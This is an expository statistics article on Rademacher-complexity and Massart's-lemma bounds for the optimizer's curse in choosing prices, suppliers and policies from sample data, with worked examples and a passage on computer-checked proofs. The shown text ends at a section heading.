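# Rademacher-complexity bounds for decisions chosen on sample data

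## Why a decision chosen on sample data looks better than it is, and how random signs measure the gap

Rademacher complexity measures how closely a set of functions can fit random noise. Statisticians use it to bound the difference between how well a decision did on the data used to choose it and how well it will do on new data. Most textbooks present the theory for prediction, where the choice is a classifier or a regression line. It applies just as well to prices, stock orders, medical treatments and delivery routes, because they are chosen the same way, by working out how well each option would have done on n past cases and picking the best.

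Suppose a firm uses that procedure to choose among five delivery companies. It tries them side by side for 25 days and records what each one costs per day. All five have the same true average cost of 100 euros a day, with a standard deviation of 20 euros, so an average over 25 days has a standard deviation of 20/√25 = 4 euros. The five averages come out at 103.1, 98.7, 95.2, 101.6 and 99.4 euros. The firm signs with the third company and budgets 95.2 euros a day, but it will pay 100 euros a day on average.

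This result is not unusual. If the averages are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the common mean, at 95.3 euros. It would be 96.6 euros with three companies and 91.0 euros with fifty. Each average is an unbiased estimate of that company's cost, but selecting the smallest one introduces a downward bias.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 article by James Smith and Robert Winkler. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart, and this still holds in the new simulation results that Smith and Winkler published in a 2007 correction to the article.

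### Gap and regret

Write $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ for the observations, which are independent and come from one distribution. A decision rule, or policy, is a map $\pi$ from what the decision maker can observe to an action; a fixed action such as "always use company 3" is the simplest kind. The rules on offer form a class $\Pi$. If rule $\pi$ costs $c(\pi,z)$ on observation $z$, its sample cost and its true cost are

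$$\hat C(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n c(\pi,Z_i),\qquad C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\,c(\pi,Z).$$

Let $\hat\pi$ be the rule with the smallest sample cost and $\pi^*$ the rule with the smallest true cost. The generalisation gap of the chosen rule is $C(\hat\pi)-\hat C(\hat\pi)$, the amount by which its true cost exceeds its sample cost. Its regret is $C(\hat\pi)-C(\pi^*)$, the amount by which its true cost exceeds that of the best rule in the class. For the delivery firm, the gap is 4.8 euros a day and the regret is zero, since no company had a lower true cost than the one it chose.

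*Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with picking treatments from randomised experiments, separates the two quantities because they matter to different people. Someone who only wants low regret cares about true outcomes but doesn't need an accurate estimate of them, while someone who has to forecast next year's spending from the winner's average does.

That the sample flatters the winner on average takes two lines to prove. For any rule $\pi$, the smallest sample cost in the class is no larger than $\hat C(\pi)$. Take expectations on both sides, and the expected smallest sample cost is at most $C(\pi)$. This holds for every $\pi$, so it holds for the best one:

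$$\mathbb{E}\,\min_{\pi}\hat C(\pi)\;\le\;\min_{\pi}C(\pi).$$

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same fact from Jensen's inequality. Because the minimum is a concave function, its expected value is at most the minimum of the expected values. The expected gap is then the sum of two non-negative parts, the shortfall $\min_\pi C(\pi)-\mathbb{E}\min_\pi\hat C(\pi)$ and the expected regret. For five equally good companies, the regret is zero, so the whole gap is shortfall.

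Bei and Wu (2026), in *The Optimizer's Windfall*, call the shortfall the hindsight gain (they maximise, so their signs are reversed). They note that it has other names elsewhere, such as the expected value of perfect information in stochastic programming. The shortfall never increases as the sample grows. An average over n + 1 observations equals the average of the n + 1 averages that each leave one observation out, and the minimum of an average is at least the average of the minima. An extra observation therefore cannot push the expected smallest sample cost further below the smallest true cost.

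*Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) points out that the probability of an over-optimistic estimate does not vanish as the sample grows. The amount by which the estimate is over-optimistic can shrink, though, and the bounds below control that amount.

### Why a bound for one rule does not cover the chosen rule

For a single rule that somebody fixed before seeing the data, the matter is simple. If costs lie between 0 and B, Hoeffding's inequality for averages of independent bounded quantities gives

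$$\Pr\big\{C(\pi)-\hat C(\pi)\ge t\big\}\le e^{-2nt^2/B^2}.$$

The inequality does not apply with $\hat\pi$ in place of $\pi$, because $\hat\pi$ depends on every observation, so the costs $c(\hat\pi,Z_1),\dots,c(\hat\pi,Z_n)$ are not independent. To see the size of the error, suppose the firm is choosing among fifty equally good companies. Each has a 5% chance of an average more than 1.64 standard deviations too low. The chance that at least one of the fifty has such an average is $1-0.95^{50}$, or 92%, and the firm will pick the company with the lowest average.

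A firm could hold back some observations and test only the winning rule on them. The winner is fixed before it is tested on those observations, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again. This bounds the gap but leaves less data for choosing a rule. It does not bound regret, because the firm does not test the losing rules on the held-back data.

The usual way round, which Wu (2021), in *Uniform bounds and empirical processes*, sets out for prediction, is to bound the gap of all rules at once:

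$$C(\hat\pi)-\hat C(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\big(C(\pi)-\hat C(\pi)\big).$$

The supremum, sup, is the least upper bound, which is the maximum when one exists. We call the right-hand side the worst gap. It does not depend on how $\hat\pi$ was chosen, so a bound on it covers any method of choosing. But the worst gap can stay large no matter how much data we collect. If no two customers have the same record and the class contains every map from records to actions, some rule takes the ideal action for each customer in the sample and an awful one for everybody else. Whether the worst gap shrinks with more data depends on how rich the class is, so we need a way to measure richness.

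### Random signs and the factor of two

Let $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$ be Rademacher signs: independent random values, each +1 or −1 with probability one half. The empirical Rademacher complexity of the costs on the sample is

$$\hat R_n=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\,\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,c(\pi,Z_i).$$

The expectation in $\hat R_n$ is over the signs alone, with the sample held fixed. Averaging $\hat R_n$ over samples gives the Rademacher complexity $R_n$. A class has high complexity if, for most patterns of signs, it contains a rule whose loss is high where the sign is +1 and low where it is −1. Such a class can match noise, so it can also match chance features of a sample.

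The expected worst gap is at most $2R_n$. The proof uses symmetrisation and has four steps, which the Binghamton University lecture notes *Rademacher complexity* present in the same order.

Start with a second sample $Z'_1,\dots,Z'_n$, independent of the real one and with the same distribution. Nobody ever collects it; it exists only in the proof, which is why many authors call it a ghost sample. Its average cost $\hat C'(\pi)$ has expectation $C(\pi)$, so the unknown true cost can give way to an average of the same form as the sample cost:

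$$\mathbb{E}\,\sup_\pi\big(C(\pi)-\hat C(\pi)\big)=\mathbb{E}\,\sup_\pi\,\mathbb{E}'\big(\hat C'(\pi)-\hat C(\pi)\big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}'$ averages over the ghost sample only.

Next comes Jensen's inequality. The supremum is convex, so moving it inside $\mathbb{E}'$ can only make the expression larger. In plain terms, picking the worst rule after seeing the ghost sample does at least as much damage as picking it before:

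$$\le\;\mathbb{E}\,\sup_\pi\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(c(\pi,Z'_i)-c(\pi,Z_i)\big).$$

Now exchange a pair. $Z_i$ and $Z'_i$ have the same distribution and are independent of everything else, so swapping them leaves the joint distribution of all 2n observations as it was. The swap also reverses the sign of the i-th difference. The expectation is therefore the same for every pattern of signs in front of the differences, and so it equals its average over random patterns:

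$$=\;\mathbb{E}\,\sup_\pi\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\big(c(\pi,Z'_i)-c(\pi,Z_i)\big).$$

Finally, split the sum. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, one for the ghost sample with signs $\sigma_i$ and one for the real sample with signs $-\sigma_i$. Reversed random signs are still random signs, so each half is equal to $R_n$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\,\sup_\pi\big(C(\pi)-\hat C(\pi)\big)\;\le\;2R_n.$$

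The same argument works for $\hat C(\pi)-C(\pi)$. The supremum now depends only on the observed costs and random signs, not on the true distribution.

### Where the exchange fails

The proof requires independence when it swaps individual observations with their counterparts in the ghost sample. If demand on Tuesday depends on demand on Monday, swapping only Tuesday's value changes the joint distribution of the two days, so the swap is not allowed. Swapping the two samples as a whole is still allowed, but that yields one random sign for the entire sum, and the proof needs n of them.

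Fitting the cost function on the same sample causes a different failure. Firms often do not observe what an untried action would have cost, so they estimate it with a predictive model and then optimise against the model. The fitted cost function $\hat c(\pi,z)$ depends on the whole sample $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$. Swapping $Z_i$ with $Z'_i$ therefore changes the function and, with it, all $n$ differences, instead of only flipping the sign of the $i$-th.

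In practice this is the normal case. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found 55 papers from the past decade of the journal *Management Science* that report gains from data-driven policies, and all but two had evaluated the policy with a predictive model. To see how much harm this can do, they simulated the placement of refugees in cities, with employment as the goal, and built the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one. Model-based evaluation reported gains of around 60% all the same. Published estimates for the real problem, from the same kind of method, run from 22% to 75%. (One of the research groups behind those estimates has since established gains without relying on a model.)

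Splitting the sample solves only part of the problem. If the evaluation model is fitted on separate data, $\hat c$ is fixed with respect to the remaining observations, and symmetrisation holds again. It then bounds the gap between the average fitted cost and the expected fitted cost, but not the gap between fitted and real cost. Bastani and colleagues construct examples with arbitrarily large spurious gains, in which a misspecified or heavily regularised model is accurate on past data, the two halves of a split share its systematic errors, and the optimiser picks the actions whose costs those errors understate.

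### How much the bound gives away

A reader may suspect that so short a proof is wasteful. For centred costs it is not, apart from a constant. Let $\bar c(\pi,z)=c(\pi,z)-C(\pi)$ be the cost with its true mean taken off, and let $\bar R_n$ be the complexity of the centred costs. Then

$$\bar R_n\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,\sup_\pi\big(C(\pi)-\hat C(\pi)\big)+\mathbb{E}\,\sup_\pi\big(\hat C(\pi)-C(\pi)\big)\;\le\;4\bar R_n.$$

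The upper bound follows from applying symmetrisation twice. The proof of the lower bound reverses the argument. It starts with the signed average of the centred costs and subtracts the same average over a ghost sample, which has expectation zero. Jensen's inequality moves the supremum inside the expectation over the ghost sample, the means cancel in each difference, and swapping paired observations removes the signs. This leaves the expected largest difference between the averages of the two samples, which is at most the expected worst error in one direction plus the expected worst error in the other.

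Koltchinskii's *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization* gives the version with absolute values. The expected worst error is at least half the complexity of the centred costs and at most twice the complexity of the original costs. If the original costs lie between 0 and 1, the lower bound can use their complexity instead, but it is then half that complexity minus $1/(2\sqrt n)$.

Some such allowance is unavoidable, because the complexity can be positive even when the gap is zero. Wu calculates the complexity of a class with just two functions, the constants −1 and +1. For large n it is close to $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, or 0.08 at n = 100. But a constant has no sampling error, so the gap is exactly zero. The random signs give a positive value because the two functions differ in level, though this difference poses no statistical difficulty.

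### From the average sample to the sample in hand

So far the bound concerns an expectation over samples, while a decision maker has only one. McDiarmid's inequality closes the distance. Suppose that changing the i-th of n independent observations, whatever the others are, changes a function g of them by at most $d_i$. Then, as Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, state it,

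$$\Pr\big\{g-\mathbb{E}\,g\ge t\big\}\le\exp\Big(-2t^2\Big/\sum_{i=1}^n d_i^2\Big).$$

Take the worst gap for g. One observation moves each rule's sample cost by at most B/n, and hence moves the supremum by at most B/n. The sum of squares is $B^2/n$. Solving for t, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every rule in the class satisfies

$$C(\pi)\;\le\;\hat C(\pi)+2R_n+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

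Hoeffding's inequality gives the same deviation term for a single fixed rule. Choosing among many rules adds only $2R_n$ to the bound.

This expected form still contains $R_n$, which depends on the unknown distribution. But $\hat R_n$ is also a function of the sample that moves by at most B/n when one observation changes, so McDiarmid's inequality applies to it too. Give each of the two events a failure probability of $\delta/2$. Replacing $2R_n$ with $2\hat R_n$ costs two further deviation terms, which makes three in all:

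$$C(\pi)\;\le\;\hat C(\pi)+2\hat R_n+3B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Everything on the right is now computable, at least in principle.

### The regret bound

Add and subtract the sample costs of the chosen rule and of the best rule:

$$C(\hat\pi)-C(\pi^*)=\big(C(\hat\pi)-\hat C(\hat\pi)\big)+\big(\hat C(\hat\pi)-\hat C(\pi^*)\big)+\big(\hat C(\pi^*)-C(\pi^*)\big).$$

The middle bracket is at most zero, because $\hat\pi$ has the smallest sample cost. The bracket before it is the gap of the chosen rule, which the worst gap covers. The last bracket concerns $\pi^*$, and $\pi^*$ does not depend on the data: nobody knows which rule it is, but it is fixed, so Hoeffding's inequality is enough. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

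$$C(\hat\pi)-C(\pi^*)\;\le\;2R_n+B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The last bracket has zero expectation, so the expected regret is at most $2R_n$. The Binghamton notes *Rademacher complexity* get $4R_n$ with the same deviation term because they also apply the uniform bound to $\pi^*$. Their bound is correct, but its complexity term is twice as large as necessary. For costs between 0 and 1 and $\delta$ = 0.05, the deviation terms are as follows.

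| Observations | Gap, expected form | Gap, computable form | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.407 | 0.272 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.129 | 0.086 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.041 | 0.027 |

With a hundred observations the computable form is nearly useless, before any complexity comes in at all.

This calculation leaves out two possible losses. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of neural network theory, splits the excess cost of a trained network into an approximation error, a statistical error of twice the uniform deviation, and an optimisation error. In the terms used here, if the solver stops at a rule whose sample cost is 0.01 above the minimum, the regret bound grows by 0.01. If the best possible rule lies outside $\Pi$, the amount by which $\pi^*$ falls short of it is an additional loss, which Rademacher complexity does not measure.

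### Computing the complexity

With two rules and three observations, the calculation can be done by hand. Over three days, route A costs 1, 0, 1 and route B costs 0, 1, 1. Each day gets a plus or minus sign, so there are eight patterns of signs. For each pattern, we add up each route's signed costs and keep the larger total.

| Signs | Route A | Route B | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 2 | 2 | 2 |
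| + + − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| + − + | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| + − − | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| − + + | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| − + − | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| − − + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| − − − | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The last column adds up to 4, and dividing by eight patterns and three days gives $\hat R_3$ = 1/6. Day three contributes nothing because the routes cost the same, so leaving it out but still dividing by three also gives 1/6. With route A alone, the signed totals would cancel across the eight patterns and the complexity would be zero, as it is for any single rule. If a class can produce every pattern of zeros and ones, the largest signed total always comes from the pattern with ones exactly where the signs are +1. The complexity is then 1/2, and the bound is vacuous because twice the complexity is 1.

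In practice, nobody can list all $2^n$ sign patterns, but it is enough to draw one at random and optimise again. Costs change sign on days marked +1 and stay the same on days marked −1, and the solver looks for the rule with the smallest total. Dividing that total by $n$ and changing its sign gives a random value whose expectation is $\hat R_n$. Bartlett and Mendelson prove that the value from a single sample and a single draw of signs is close to $R_n$ with high probability. For costs between 0 and 1 and $n = 1{,}000$, the error is below 0.09 with probability 95%. Averaging over more draws reduces the part of the error that comes from the signs.

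For yes-or-no classification, Koltchinskii interprets the procedure as training the classifier again on randomly relabelled data. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $\hat R_n$ is one half minus the expected lowest error rate on coin-flip labels. A class whose lowest error rate on such labels averages 45% therefore has complexity 0.05, while one that can always fit them perfectly has complexity 0.5.

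An optimisation problem that is easy to solve on the real data can become hard on the signed data, because reversing the sign of a convex cost makes it concave. If the solver stops short of the true maximum, the value it returns is too small and the guarantee is lost. Koltchinskii acknowledges this difficulty, as do Bartlett and Mendelson.

Most applications therefore bound the complexity mathematically. For a finite list of rules, Massart's lemma gives a bound that depends on the logarithm of the number of rules. For costs that vary smoothly with the decision, the bound uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in cost to the change in decision or prediction that caused it. If a bill changes by at most 30 euros for each hour that arrival moves earlier or later, the constant is at most 30 euros per hour. The contraction lemma then bounds the complexity of the costs by this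 constant times the complexity of the decisions.

### Origins and computer-checked proofs

The idea of bounding all deviations at once goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who in 1971 studied when the frequencies of many events converge uniformly to their probabilities. Random signs were already familiar in analysis and probability. By Koltchinskii's account, they entered the study of such deviations through his own work in 1981, David Pollard's in 1982 and, above all, Evarist Giné and Joel Zinn's in 1984, and made the original proofs much simpler. They remained a tool for proofs until Koltchinskii published a method in 2001 that computes the signed supremum from the data and uses it as a penalty on rich classes. Bartlett and Mendelson then stated risk bounds for a general decision problem with an input, an action and a loss that depends on the action and the outcome. Their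 definition of Rademacher complexity includes a factor of 2/n and an absolute value, so constants from their paper do not transfer directly to the formulas above.

The main steps now have computer-checked proofs. In *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) proved symmetrisation, McDiarmid's inequality and the resulting high-probability bound in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Earlier formal proofs had covered narrower cases such as finite classes. The project took more than two years of mostly manual work, with AI systems helping on routine steps from mid-2025. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) formalised the sharper theory that considers only rules close to the best one. Their 30,000 lines took about 500 hours of supervised work. The humans planned the proofs, and an AI agent, Claude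 Code, wrote them out.

Checking the proofs revealed a condition that textbooks tend to leave implicit. The supremum over an uncountable class may not be a random variable, so its expectation may be undefined. Sonoda and colleagues prove the bound for countable classes and extend it to classes with a continuous parameter, provided the cost is continuous in that parameter for every observation. Stock orders usually meet this condition, but prices do not, because a customer who will pay up to 20 euros brings in 20 euros at a price of 20 and nothing at 20.01. Shops charge whole cents, however, so the set of prices is countable and the theorem for countable classes covers it.

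## Choosing one of fifty prices: Massart's lemma

A seller must choose a single price for all customers from 50 candidates, which are the even numbers from 2 to 100 euros. The sample consists of the valuations of 1,000 past customers, where a customer's valuation is the most they would have paid. The seller knows these valuations because the customers bid in an auction that gave them no reason to bid more or less than their valuation. At a price p, a customer brings in p if their valuation is at least p, and nothing otherwise. The seller can therefore calculate what each candidate price would have earned from each past customer, and picks the price with the highest average revenue.

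Dividing all amounts by 100 puts revenue between 0 and 1. Cost is minus revenue, so the gap is the chosen price's average revenue in the sample minus its expected revenue from a new customer. For example, if valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 100 euros, the best price is 50 euros, which earns 25 euros per customer on average, or 0.25 after scaling.

Each price has a vector of 1,000 revenues, one per customer, and the complexity of the list depends only on these 50 vectors. (The minus sign makes no difference, since the signs are random anyway.)

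### The lemma and its proof

Let A be a finite set of N vectors with n entries each, and let r, the radius, be the largest Euclidean length among them. Massart's lemma states that

$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma\max_{a\in A}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i a_i\;\le\;\frac{r\sqrt{2\ln N}}{n}.$$

The usual reference for Massart's lemma is Massart (2000), *Some applications of concentration inequalities to statistics*. The proof below follows the lecture notes *Rademacher Complexity and Massart's Lemma*.

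Write M for the largest signed total, $\max_a\sum_i\sigma_i a_i$. The expectation of a maximum is awkward, while the expectation of a sum is easy. Exponentials allow us to replace one with the other, because the largest of N positive numbers is at most their sum. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality gives the first step below, and the independence of the signs gives the last:

$$e^{\lambda\mathbb{E}M}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda M}\;\le\;\sum_{a\in A}\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda\sum_i\sigma_i a_i}\;=\;\sum_{a\in A}\prod_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda\sigma_i a_i}.$$

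Hoeffding's lemma bounds each factor. If a random quantity X has mean zero and lies in an interval of length ℓ, then $\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda X}\le e^{\lambda^2\ell^2/8}$. Here $\sigma_i a_i$ is either $a_i$ or $-a_i$, so ℓ is $2|a_i|$ and the factor is at most $e^{\lambda^2a_i^2/2}$. For a random sign, this also follows from comparing two power series. With $x=\lambda a_i$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{\sigma_i x}=\frac{e^{x}+e^{-x}}2=\sum_{k\ge0}\frac{x^{2k}}{(2k)!}\;\le\;\sum_{k\ge0}\frac{x^{2k}}{2^k\,k!}=e^{x^2/2},$$

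because $(2k)!$ is at least $2^k\,k!$.

Multiplying the n factors adds their exponents, which come to at most $\lambda^2r^2/2$ for every vector. The sum over the set has N such terms, so $e^{\lambda\mathbb{E}M}\le N e^{\lambda^2r^2/2}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

$$\mathbb{E}M\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda r^2}{2}.$$

Increasing λ reduces the first term and increases the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at $\lambda=\sqrt{2\ln N}/r$, where it is $r\sqrt{2\ln N}$. Dividing by n completes the proof.

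### Fifty prices, a thousand customers

A vector of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1 has length at most √1,000 = 31.6. With N = 50, $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ is 2.80, so the complexity is at most 2.80 × 31.6/1,000 = 0.088. The lecture notes *Rademacher Bounds and Rademacher Calculus* state the result for finite classes in this form, as $\sqrt{2\ln N/n}$ for values of size at most 1. Symmetrisation doubles the complexity bound, giving a gap bound of 0.177, or 17.70 euros per customer. The best price earns only 25 euros per customer.

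Subtracting the same vector v from all 50 revenue vectors can reduce the radius without changing the complexity. Every signed total, including the largest, falls by $\sum_i\sigma_iv_i$, which has expectation zero. Subtracting ½ from every revenue leaves entries between −½ and ½ and reduces the radius to 15.8. This halves both bounds, to 0.044 for the complexity and 0.088 for the gap.

Anderson and Towsner (2026), in *High-Arity Rademacher Complexity and Uniform Laws of Large Numbers*, centre at the midpoint in this way. Akshay Krishnamurthy's lecture notes *Rademacher complexity* subtract the average of the vectors instead. The midpoint is safer when we know only the revenues' range, while the average does better when the vectors lie close together.

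The seller can also compute the radius from the data, since the lemma holds for any fixed sample. With evenly spread valuations, a price p (after scaling) earns p from a fraction 1 − p of customers, so its vector has length close to $\sqrt{n\,p^2(1-p)}$. The longest vector, for a price of about 67 euros, has length 12.2, which gives a complexity of about 0.034 without centring.

### Random signs cost a factor of two here

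Hoeffding's lemma also applies directly to the sampling errors, without a ghost sample or random signs. For a fixed price, the difference between expected cost and observed cost has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1. Its exponential moment is therefore at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. Repeating the proof with this factor in place of $e^{\lambda^2a_i^2/2}$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\max_{\pi}\big(C(\pi)-\hat C(\pi)\big)\;\le\;\frac1n\Big(\frac{\ln N}{\lambda}+\frac{n\lambda}{8}\Big)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2n}}\qquad\text{at }\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{8\ln N}{n}}.$$

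For 50 prices and 1,000 customers this is 0.044, exactly half of what the random signs gave. The same figure bounds the expected regret.

The bound loosens by a factor of √2 at each of two steps. The first step introduces the ghost sample but keeps the two samples together. Each difference is then the sum of two independent errors, so its exponential moment is at most $e^{\lambda^2/4}$, and the bound becomes $\sqrt{\ln N/n}$, or 0.063, which is √2 times the direct bound. The second step splits the difference into two suprema.

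The direct route also wins when the seller wants a guarantee that holds with high probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, a single price has a gap above t with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. The probability that at least one of N prices does is at most N times as large (the union bound). Setting $Ne^{-2nt^2}=\delta$ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every price has a gap of at most

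$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

At δ = 0.05 this is 0.059. Combining symmetrisation with McDiarmid's inequality gives a bound of 0.088 + 0.039 = 0.127. The Binghamton notes *Rademacher complexity* use the union bound for finite classes and introduce random signs only because the union bound fails for infinite ones. A seller who wrote down a short list of prices in advance has no reason to use anything other than the union bound.

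### How tight the bound is

We can check how far the 0.044 bound could be lowered by replacing the prices with 50 options that each pay 1 or 0 with equal probability, independently across options and customers. Every option has a true average of 0.5, so any excess over 0.5 in the winner's sample average is due to luck.

An average over 1,000 customers has a standard deviation of 0.5/√1,000 = 0.0158 and is very nearly normal. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives 4.498 standard deviations as the expected distance between the largest and smallest of 50 normal values. By symmetry, the largest is on average half that distance above the mean, or 2.249 standard deviations, so the expected excess is 0.036. The direct bound is 24% higher than this, and no bound that uses only the number of options, the number of customers and the range of payoffs can go below 0.036.

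In this example, the Rademacher complexity equals the expected worst gap, because every centred payoff is ½ or −½ with equal probability and multiplying by a random sign does not change that. The complexity is 0.036. Symmetrisation doubles it to 0.071, although the factor of two is unnecessary here. Massart's lemma then raises the bound from 0.071 to 0.088.

For large N, the constant in the lemma is the best possible. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret* (Orabona and Pal, 2015) proves lower bounds for the expected maximum of independent normal variables and of independent sums of signs, and their leading term also approaches $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations. At N = 50, however, the explicit lower bound for normal variables is only about 0.02 standard deviations, while the true expected maximum is 2.249.

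*Notes on constants for maxima of Rademacher averages* (Chang, 2026) gives a lower bound, useful at every size, for the largest error in either direction. The upper bound for this error has ln(2N) in place of ln N. With independent signs, that upper bound (capped at 1) is at most about 1.67 times the true value.

### Neighbouring prices move together

Revenues at nearby prices are strongly correlated, so fifty prices give far fewer than fifty separate chances for a sample average to be high by luck. If valuations are spread evenly, only about 20 of the 1,000 customers would pay 50 euros but not 52. A sample with more customers than expected willing to pay 50 euros therefore almost always has more than expected willing to pay 52. The correlation between the two revenues is 0.96, compared with 0.11 between revenues at 10 and 90 euros.

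The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the largest error in the share of customers above a threshold, over all thresholds at once. Revenue is the price times the share of customers who buy, and no scaled price exceeds 1, so the same bound applies to the error in revenue. The lecture slides *Even More Rademacher* (2022) give the bound as $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, or 0.043 for 1,000 customers at δ = 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound for the error of a single price in either direction, so the bound is no larger for all prices together than for one.

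Adding up the probabilities over all error sizes turns this into a bound of 0.028 on the expected worst error. The bound holds for any distribution of valuations, so the expected worst error for the 50 prices can never reach 0.036, the value for 50 unrelated options.

Massart's lemma doesn't account for similarity between the vectors because it uses only their number and their largest length. The proof replaces the maximum with a sum, which loosens the bound when two vectors are nearly equal, because their exponentials are large for the same patterns of signs and the sum counts both. Centring at the average removes the problem only when all the vectors lie close to one point. With prices from 2 to 100 euros, each vector is close to the next, but the first and last are far apart.

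The loss can be large. The slides apply the lemma to the n + 1 ways a threshold can divide n customers. For 1,000 customers and δ = 0.05, the resulting bound is 0.285, more than six times the 0.043 above.

### Longer lists

The bound grows very slowly with N, as the square root of its logarithm. The table compares it with the expected excess for independent yes-or-no options, again with 1,000 customers. For the expected excess, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the expected largest of N standard normal values by $(0.2069\ln\ln N+0.942)^4$, for N up to 100 million.

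| Candidates | Independent options | Direct bound | Bound from random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.036 | 0.044 | 0.088 |
| 5,000 | 0.058 | 0.065 | 0.131 |
| 5 million | 0.082 | 0.088 | 0.176 |

Making the list 100,000 times as long doubles the bound, and just under 4,000 customers would bring the bound back to 0.044. The direct bound's relative error also shrinks as the list grows, from a 24% overestimate at 50 options to 12% at 5,000 and 7% at 5 million.

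### When the data shaped the list

Both arguments require a list that does not depend on the sample. If the list does depend on it, the bound can fail completely. *Generalization Bounds with Data-dependent Fractal Dimensions* (2023) likewise states Massart's lemma for a fixed set and applies it to a hypothesis set fixed in advance.

Suppose the seller sees the data and then writes down a single rule that charges each of the 1,000 past customers exactly their valuation and everybody else 100 euros. The list has one entry and ln 1 = 0, so the bound on the expected gap is zero. But with evenly spread valuations, the rule earns about 50 euros per customer on the sample and nothing from new customers.

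N should count every candidate that could have been on the list, whatever the data had been. Suppose the seller tries the 50 prices, finds the best, and then tries every multiple of 10 cents within 1.90 euros of it. The seller tries at most 88 prices on any one sample, but different samples can lead to different neighbourhoods, which together contain all 1,000 multiples of 10 cents up to 100 euros. N is therefore 1,000, and the direct bound is 0.059 rather than the 0.047 that N = 88 would give.

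Often the seller followed no fixed procedure, and nobody can say which prices might have come up. The safest approach is then to count every price the seller could have charged. There are 10,000 whole-cent prices up to 100 euros, which gives a bound of 0.068 that holds however the seller arrived at the list.

The seller can also split the sample, using any method to draw up the list from 200 of the customers and then choosing among its prices using the other 800. With 50 prices, the bound is then 0.049.

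The direct argument fails when the set of candidates is infinite, and random signs can then be worth using despite their factor of two. After symmetrisation removes the true costs, only results on the sample matter, so candidates with identical results on the sample count as one. The direct argument has to count them separately because they may differ on new cases.

*Generalization Guarantees for Learning Branch-and-Cut Policies in Integer Programming* (2025) uses Massart's lemma to choose settings for optimisation software. The possible settings form a continuum, but on any given sample of problems they produce only finitely many different vectors of results, so the lemma applies with N equal to that number. This approach does not work for a seller who may charge any price, because even a tiny change in the price changes what each buyer pays, so there are infinitely many revenue vectors.

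## Choosing any price: Dudley's entropy integral

Suppose the seller may now charge any price from 0 to 1, with all amounts scaled as before. There are then infinitely many revenue vectors, so Massart's lemma does not apply directly. Revenue also has no Lipschitz constant, which would have guaranteed that nearby prices bring in similar revenues. The revenue from a customer drops to zero as soon as the price passes their valuation, so the change in revenue can be arbitrarily large relative to the change in price.

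### From prices to yes-or-no patterns

The revenue from customer i at price p is p times the answer to a yes-or-no question, which is 1 if the valuation $v_i$ is at least p and 0 otherwise. Everybody faces the same price, so p comes out of the signed average:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,p\,\mathbf 1\{v_i\ge p\}\;=\;p\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\mathbf 1\{v_i\ge p\}.$$

Because p is at most 1, multiplying a positive average by p cannot increase it. Multiplying a negative average by p can raise it, but never above zero, which is the average for the pattern in which nobody buys. If we include that pattern, the complexity of the revenues is at most that of the patterns of answers.

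There are at most n + 1 such patterns. If we sort the customers from highest valuation to lowest, then at any price the first k buy and the others do not, for some k between 0 and n. With valuations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the possible patterns are 000, 100, 110 and 111. The pattern 010 cannot occur, because the first customer would pay any price that the second would.

Massart's lemma applies to this finite set. After we subtract ½ from every entry, each pattern has length √n/2, and so

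$$\hat R_n\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n+1)}{2n}}.$$

For 10,000 customers this is 0.021 (without centring it would be 0.043). The bound falls at the rate $\sqrt{\log n/n}$.

### The exact complexity of the patterns

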